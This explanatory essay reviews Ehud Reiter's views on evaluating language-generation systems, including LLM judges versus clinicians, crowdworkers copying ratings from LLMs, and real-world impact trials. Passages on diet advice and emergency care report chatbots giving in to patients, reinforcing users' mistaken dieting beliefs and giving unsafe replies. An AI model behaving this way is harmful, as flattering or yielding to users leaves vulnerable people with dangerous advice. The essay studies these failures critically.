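Estimates of how many survey responses are AI-written vary widely. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found likely AI-written text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in about 16% of 400 responses from another company. Prolific funded that study and created its detection tool. CADE's *Study finds AI-generated responses flooding research platforms* reports that Max Planck researchers found that nearly half of respondents pasted their answers, though pasted answers don't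 always come from an LLM.

The effect on a validation study depends heavily on which figure is right. Suppose an LLM judge agrees with genuine raters on 60% of texts, and cheating raters copy their answers from the same LLM, so they always agree with it. If 9% of ratings come from cheats, measured agreement rises only to about 64% (0.91 × 60% + 9%). If half of ratings do, it rises to 80%, which would make a mediocre judge look good.

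Common quality checks may not catch crowdworkers who copy their ratings from LLMs. For example, Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation*, made crowdworkers pass a training task and dropped those who agreed too little with the others. This is a sensible way to remove careless raters, but raters who copy from similar LLMs will tend to agree with each other. In Asher and colleagues' data, the suspected cheats outperformed the other participants. Recruiting people the researchers know or supervising the rating is safer, but it costs more and loses much of the convenience of crowdsourcing.

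### Models that change or disappear

Vendors sometimes withdraw models as well as changing them. Reiter once reviewed a paper that used text-davinci-003, a formerly popular OpenAI model. He could no longer find the model anywhere, so even the paper's authors could not have repeated their experiment.

Many researchers don't record enough detail for others to tell whether the model has changed. Only 62 of the 212 papers that Balloccu and colleagues reviewed gave the model's version or the dates of the experiment. LLMs can also give different answers to the same prompt. Setting the temperature (which controls randomness) to zero reduces this variation, but Reiter notes that it may affect quality.

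His main remedy is to use an open model and keep a fixed copy, though he adds that reviewers may then complain that the researchers did not use the best models. There is some evidence that using an open model lowers the quality of judging. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) asked judges to rate answers on five criteria, such as correctness and style, and then give an overall verdict. The ratings did not explain 26% of the variation in verdicts for the closed GPT-4o-mini, but 52% for the open QwQ-32B and 71% for the open DeepSeek-R1-32B, even with step-by-step reasoning switched on. However, a verdict that departs from the judge's own ratings isn't necessarily wrong, and both open models were fairly small.

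The accuracy figures from Pombal and colleagues suggest that the accuracy lost by using an open model as the judge depends on the task. When checking whether simple instructions were followed, the open gpt-oss-120B matched GPT-5 with 91% of verdicts correct, compared with 84% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On code, it scored 91% and GPT-5 scored 97%, while the other open models scored between 46% and 79%.

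Researchers can also use both open and closed models. Sedoc and colleagues ran an open DeepSeek model on their own hardware alongside three closed judges, so that others could repeat at least that part of the evaluation. But a fixed judge that anyone can download is easy for developers to build into their systems, so better replicability can make circularity worse.

### Do vendors favour flattering evaluations?

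Reiter wrote in 2025 that he strongly suspects the big LLM vendors, especially OpenAI, of pushing evaluations that make their systems look good. Much of his argument is about incentives. In his December 2025 post, he says vendors have noticed that good benchmark results raise their valuations, while criticism from "obscure academics" doesn't lower them.

Reiter's best evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where members of the public choose between two models' answers. In *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed* (2025), he reports that Singh and colleagues found big vendors submitting many variants of a model and publishing only the best result. This inflates scores even if every variant is equally good. With ten equally good variants and normally distributed errors, the best score is on average about 1.5 standard errors too high.

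His other example is weaker. OpenAI promoted a modified version of SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, and Reiter suspects that it chose the modifications that most favoured its own models, though he agrees that the changes fixed real problems. He also cites an outside tester who got much lower scores for OpenAI's o1 model than OpenAI had reported.

Neither case involved an LLM judge. GPT-5 rated its own medical answers generously, which shows that a vendor could get flattering results from its own judge without intending to, but not that any vendor has chosen a judge for that reason. Many academics use OpenAI models as judges, but this may just be because they are cheap and convenient. Sedoc and colleagues paid less than $60 for their three closed judges, two of them from OpenAI, to rate more than 11,000 texts on four criteria.

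## Why Reiter keeps expert and real-world evaluation

### Accurate answers that are wrong to give

A factually correct text can still be the wrong thing to tell its reader. In his July 2024 slides, Reiter shows how Med-PaLM, Google's medical model, answered a question about ear pain. It listed infections and earwax, then added that ear pain can be a sign of a brain tumour or a stroke. A doctor objected that they would never say this to a patient because it would cause so much stress and anxiety. They would instead tell the patient to see a doctor if the pain persisted or got worse.

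Reiter's main evidence is a study of diet advice. In *Ask the experts*, Balloccu, Reiter and colleagues (2024) had 816 crowdworkers each describe three of their own problems with healthy eating. The researchers worked with nutrition experts to write prompts that made ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, reply to each problem in four ways: restate it, offer comfort, put it in a more positive light, and suggest something to do. ChatGPT wrote ten versions of each reply, for a total of 97,920 texts. Thirteen nutrition experts divided these up and labelled each one safe or unsafe.

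The experts judged about 85% of the replies to be safe. Reiter describes the other 15% as inappropriate or unsafe. These replies were unhelpful, made people feel worse or encouraged bad habits, but he says few were factually wrong. For example, one person wrote that pills for depression and anxiety had made them gain weight. ChatGPT suggested keeping a journal of food and exercise, which the experts considered very dangerous advice for someone being treated for depression. Replies about mental health were the least safe, with 77% to 81% passing.

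The 15% can include harmless replies, because a reply also had to do its job to count as safe. A "comfort" message that offered no comfort could fail. Most of the texts had a label from only one expert, and on the 400 that all thirteen labelled, agreement was middling (multi-rater kappa of 0.38 to 0.53, depending on the type of reply). The experts also complained that many of the replies they had passed as safe were useless.

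In June 2024 Reiter wrote that his group had not been able to get LLMs to replicate these ratings robustly, and in his July slides he said they "tried and failed" to detect such problems automatically. The attempt Balloccu and colleagues published is weaker evidence than these statements suggest. They trained BERT and similar small models, with 66 to 140 million parameters, to label replies as safe or unsafe, and none learned to do it. They did not prompt a large model to act as a judge. Reiter may have had other tests in mind, but he gives no details.

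Reiter also cites a 2024 study in which Magesh and colleagues had legal experts annotate legal texts written by LLMs. The experts found many problems, and Reiter doubts that LLMs could have found them. He doesn't mention anyone testing this.

All of this evidence is from 2024 or earlier, and ChatGPT wrote the diet replies in the winter of 2022–23. More recent studies have compared LLM judges directly with clinicians.

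### LLM judges compared with clinicians

The study closest to Reiter's diet example is also fairly old. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians to choose the better of two answers to each of 25 questions. A GPT-4 judge agreed with them 64% of the time, or 68% when the prompt told it to act as a dietitian. The dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time. The agreement rates were slightly lower when ten psychologists compared answers to 25 mental health questions. The judge tended to favour detailed answers and often missed harmful advice that the experts noticed.

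Later LLM judges have done better when the evidence they need is in the text. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six physicians rate answers to 100 real patients' questions. On correctness and relevance, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. It did not do so on whether an answer communicated risks, which the physicians themselves often disagreed about. A third of the answers came from GPT-4, a model closely related to the judge. Bologna and colleagues recommend LLM judges only as a supplement to experts.

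In *LLMs as Medical Safety Judges*, Diekmann, Fensore and colleagues (2025) tested five open models on 1,080 answers to health questions. On average, the models agreed with the medical annotators 98% of the time on whether an answer fitted the scientific consensus, 70% on how much harm it could do, and 49% on empathy. The 98% figure makes the models look better than they are, because nearly all the answers were sound and a judge that approved everything would have scored well. So the researchers also had ChatGPT write 35 plausible but false answers. The judges missed only one, which said that a tick-borne disease spreads through unpasteurised milk, as several other diseases do.

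*SycoEval-EM* (2026) has the most favourable result. It compared the judgments of a panel of three LLMs with those of two physicians on whether a chatbot had given in to the patient in 95 simulated emergency-care conversations. The panel's kappa with each physician was 0.94 to 0.96, and the physicians' kappa with each other was 0.94. But the panel never used the label "avoidance", which the physicians gave to 5% and 11% of the conversations.

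LLM judges do much worse at noticing what an answer leaves out. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three models to separate complete medical answers from incomplete ones, which omit something a patient needs to know to stay safe. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a judge scores a random complete answer above a random incomplete one, so guessing gives 0.5. The judges scored 0.49 to 0.56 on answers where clinicians had recorded the omissions, and up to 0.66 on a second dataset, where GPT-4.1 had applied criteria written by clinicians.

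Adjusting the threshold didn't help. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only about a quarter of the time. In one case the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the patient's abdomen, while the judge wanted a list of conditions that make exercise unsafe. The strongest judge tested was GPT-5 Mini, so a larger model might do better.

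*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) had a similar result for rare diseases. LLM judges' scores for completeness had almost no correlation with those of two clinicians (about 0.12). The correlation was somewhat higher for scores on whether an answer gave precise ages and timings (0.34 to 0.39).

Summaries of patient records may be easier to evaluate, because a judge that has the records can check what is missing. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that Croxford and colleagues found high agreement between LLM judges and people on clinical summaries. In *Beyond the Individual* (2026), a judge's scores for machine-written clinical notes correlated with physicians' scores at 0.66 to 0.86 on one dataset. These results are more encouraging for evaluating the overnight patient summary than for evaluating a chatbot that gives diet advice.

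*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and concluded that LLM judges often agree moderately or strongly with experts, but that agreement varies a lot by task. So Reiter was right that experts remain necessary for some safety judgments, but "safety" is too broad a category, because an LLM can be nearly as good as a physician at spotting a chatbot that gives in to a patient and close to useless at spotting a missing warning. These studies also measured only agreement with clinicians, who can be wrong about how patients will react.

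### What happens to real users

Reiter says that LLMs cannot do impact evaluation because, by definition, it requires real use. This is true, but an LLM might still be able to predict the result. For example, a developer might have an LLM play a patient and talk to a medical chatbot, instead of testing the chatbot with human users.

In his May 2026 paper, Reiter cites a randomised study by Bean and colleagues (2026) that used written medical scenarios to test how well LLMs help members of the public with health questions. The LLMs did well when they received the scenario directly and when they talked to a simulated user. They did much worse with human users, who often explained things in a confused way. Relying on simulated users would have badly misled a developer about how well the LLMs worked with real ones.

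A better simulator might have come closer, but the developer would need data from real people to know whether it had. The study also doesn't meet Reiter's definition of impact evaluation, because the participants worked from scenarios instead of asking about their own illnesses. He says a study of real patients would be even better.

*We Should Evaluate Real-World Impact* (Reiter, 2026) describes a full clinical trial that Reiter once ran of STOP, an NLG system that wrote personalised letters encouraging people to give up smoking. The researchers recruited 2,553 smokers, who all filled in a questionnaire, and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group received STOP's letters, another a standard letter, and the third only a thank-you note. Six months later the researchers asked who had quit and checked the answers with saliva tests.

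STOP's personalised letters didn't work. The group that received the standard letter had the highest quitting rate, though the difference was not statistically significant. An expert or an LLM could have judged whether the personalised letters were clear and accurate, but not whether they made anyone stop smoking.

By contrast, the Babytalk experiment was task-based, with doctors making decisions in an artificial setting. Reiter's student Francesco Moramarco did both kinds of study for a program that summarises medical consultations. In the task-based study, clinicians listened to mock consultations with actors and corrected the program's summaries. For the impact evaluation, Moramarco measured how long 20 clinicians spent writing summaries of real consultations, then how long they spent correcting the program's summaries after deployment. Correcting was 9% faster than writing, which Reiter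 says may be too little to justify the cost.

People can also misjudge a tool's effects. In *More on evaluating impact*, Reiter describes a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 real programming tasks, half of them with AI tools. The developers thought the tools had helped, but they took 19% longer when using them. The trial is a good example of why ratings can't replace measuring outcomes, though it is weak evidence about today's coding tools, which are much more capable.

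### The survey of published papers

Reiter measured how rare impact evaluation is by searching the ACL Anthology, the main online archive of NLP papers. He read the abstracts of all 122 papers in the industry track of EMNLP 2024, a large conference, and then the full text of any that seemed relevant. Ten of the 122 measured a deployed system's impact. He used these ten to choose search terms such as "A/B test" and "deployed", then searched the titles and abstracts of the whole archive.

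The search covered 105,850 papers and returned 537, of which 41 reported numbers on real-world impact. Four industry-track papers that the search had missed brought the total to 45, or 0.04% of the archive. Only 14 of the 45 described the impact study in even moderate detail, and the only clinical trial was Reiter's own.

Reiter's estimate of 0.1% allows for papers his search missed. His search terms had found only six of the ten industry-track papers. If they missed the same share elsewhere, the true figure would be about 0.06%, which is within his range of 0.05% to 0.2%. Impact evaluation is extremely rare at any of these rates. But the archive includes theoretical papers, which Reiter agrees don't need impact evaluation, and leaves out medical journals, which publish some trials of NLP systems. The rate among papers that ought to measure impact must be higher, though he doesn't estimate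 it.

### Objections to impact evaluation

Reiter thinks that people who claim to do science should measure real-world impact at least some of the time, though he doesn't mind companies using quick tests to develop products. A reader of his *We should evaluate real-world impact!* commented that automatic metrics are an affordable approximation of real-world impact. Reiter replied that nobody knows whether they are, because NLP researchers have hardly any real-world outcomes to check them against.

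Some impact studies are also fairly easy to run. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows different versions of a service to different customers. Reiter cites one in which an online shop showed 88,106 visitors either generic or customised machine translations of reviews, and the customised ones raised the purchase rate by 8.7%. Studies of whether people stop smoking are harder to run because the outcome takes months to measure, while a shop already records purchases.

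Reiter hopes that impact studies will let researchers calibrate their cheaper metrics, but he doesn't explain how. Most of these studies cover only one or two systems, far too few to show whether a judge's scores predict impact. Researchers would need an outcome for each text. Moramarco and colleagues recorded one in their mock consultations by timing how long clinicians took to correct each summary. No automatic metric predicted correction time well, and the best was simple edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another. Repeating the study with LLM judges and real consultations would directly test whether the judges' scores predict outcomes in real use.

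The same reader pointed out that developers can change an LLM's behaviour just by rewriting a prompt, so a trial may be out of date before it ends. Reiter partly answers this in a June 2026 post, where he argues for more qualitative evaluation, such as interviews, focus groups and close analysis of errors. He thinks insights from this work may remain valid long after new models make the numerical results obsolete.

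His own diet study suggests this is only partly true. In interviews, the nutrition experts said that ChatGPT never refused to help, even with problems it could not handle, and that it reinforced users' mistaken beliefs about dieting. Balloccu and colleagues noted that OpenAI had since added safety measures, so ChatGPT might now refuse, which would make the first finding obsolete too. The observation that a safe reply can be useless has lasted better because it is about what evaluators should look for rather than how one model behaves.

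Ethics is a harder problem. Reiter accepts that researchers must show a system won't harm people before letting them use it, but he also says the best way to measure harm is to deploy the system and see what happens. Researchers can partly avoid this conflict by keeping a person in charge, as Moramarco did when doctors corrected every summary. That works less well for a chatbot that talks directly to patients, where expert annotation has to come first.

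Companies can run impact studies more easily than academics, but several people have told Reiter that their employers treat the results as confidential. He adds that companies are very reluctant to publish bad results about their own products. So he argues that academics should stay involved, sometimes in partnership with companies, as his group did with Babylon Health. But an academic who needs a company's system and users may also need its permission to publish. Of the 45 papers in his survey, 32 came from industry tracks, so the published evidence probably makes deployed systems look better than they are.

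By 2026 Reiter was also calling for more safety evaluation, which measures a system's worst behaviour rather than its average. He argues that a medical LLM is unacceptable if even 0.1% of its outputs are harmful. Impact studies are poorly suited to finding harmful outputs this rare. At that rate, experts would need to check about 3,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing one, whereas Moramarco's comparison of errors used 20 summaries of each kind.

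Reiter thinks safety evaluation will almost certainly require monitoring deployed systems. Experts can't read every reply from a widely used chatbot, so an LLM will probably have to do much of the screening. His 2024 slides list LLM-based evaluation among the ways to find rare bad outputs, with the note "Caution needed". An LLM monitor could catch many false claims, but judging by DeLucia and colleagues' evidence, it would miss many dangerous omissions unless experts read nearly everything anyway.
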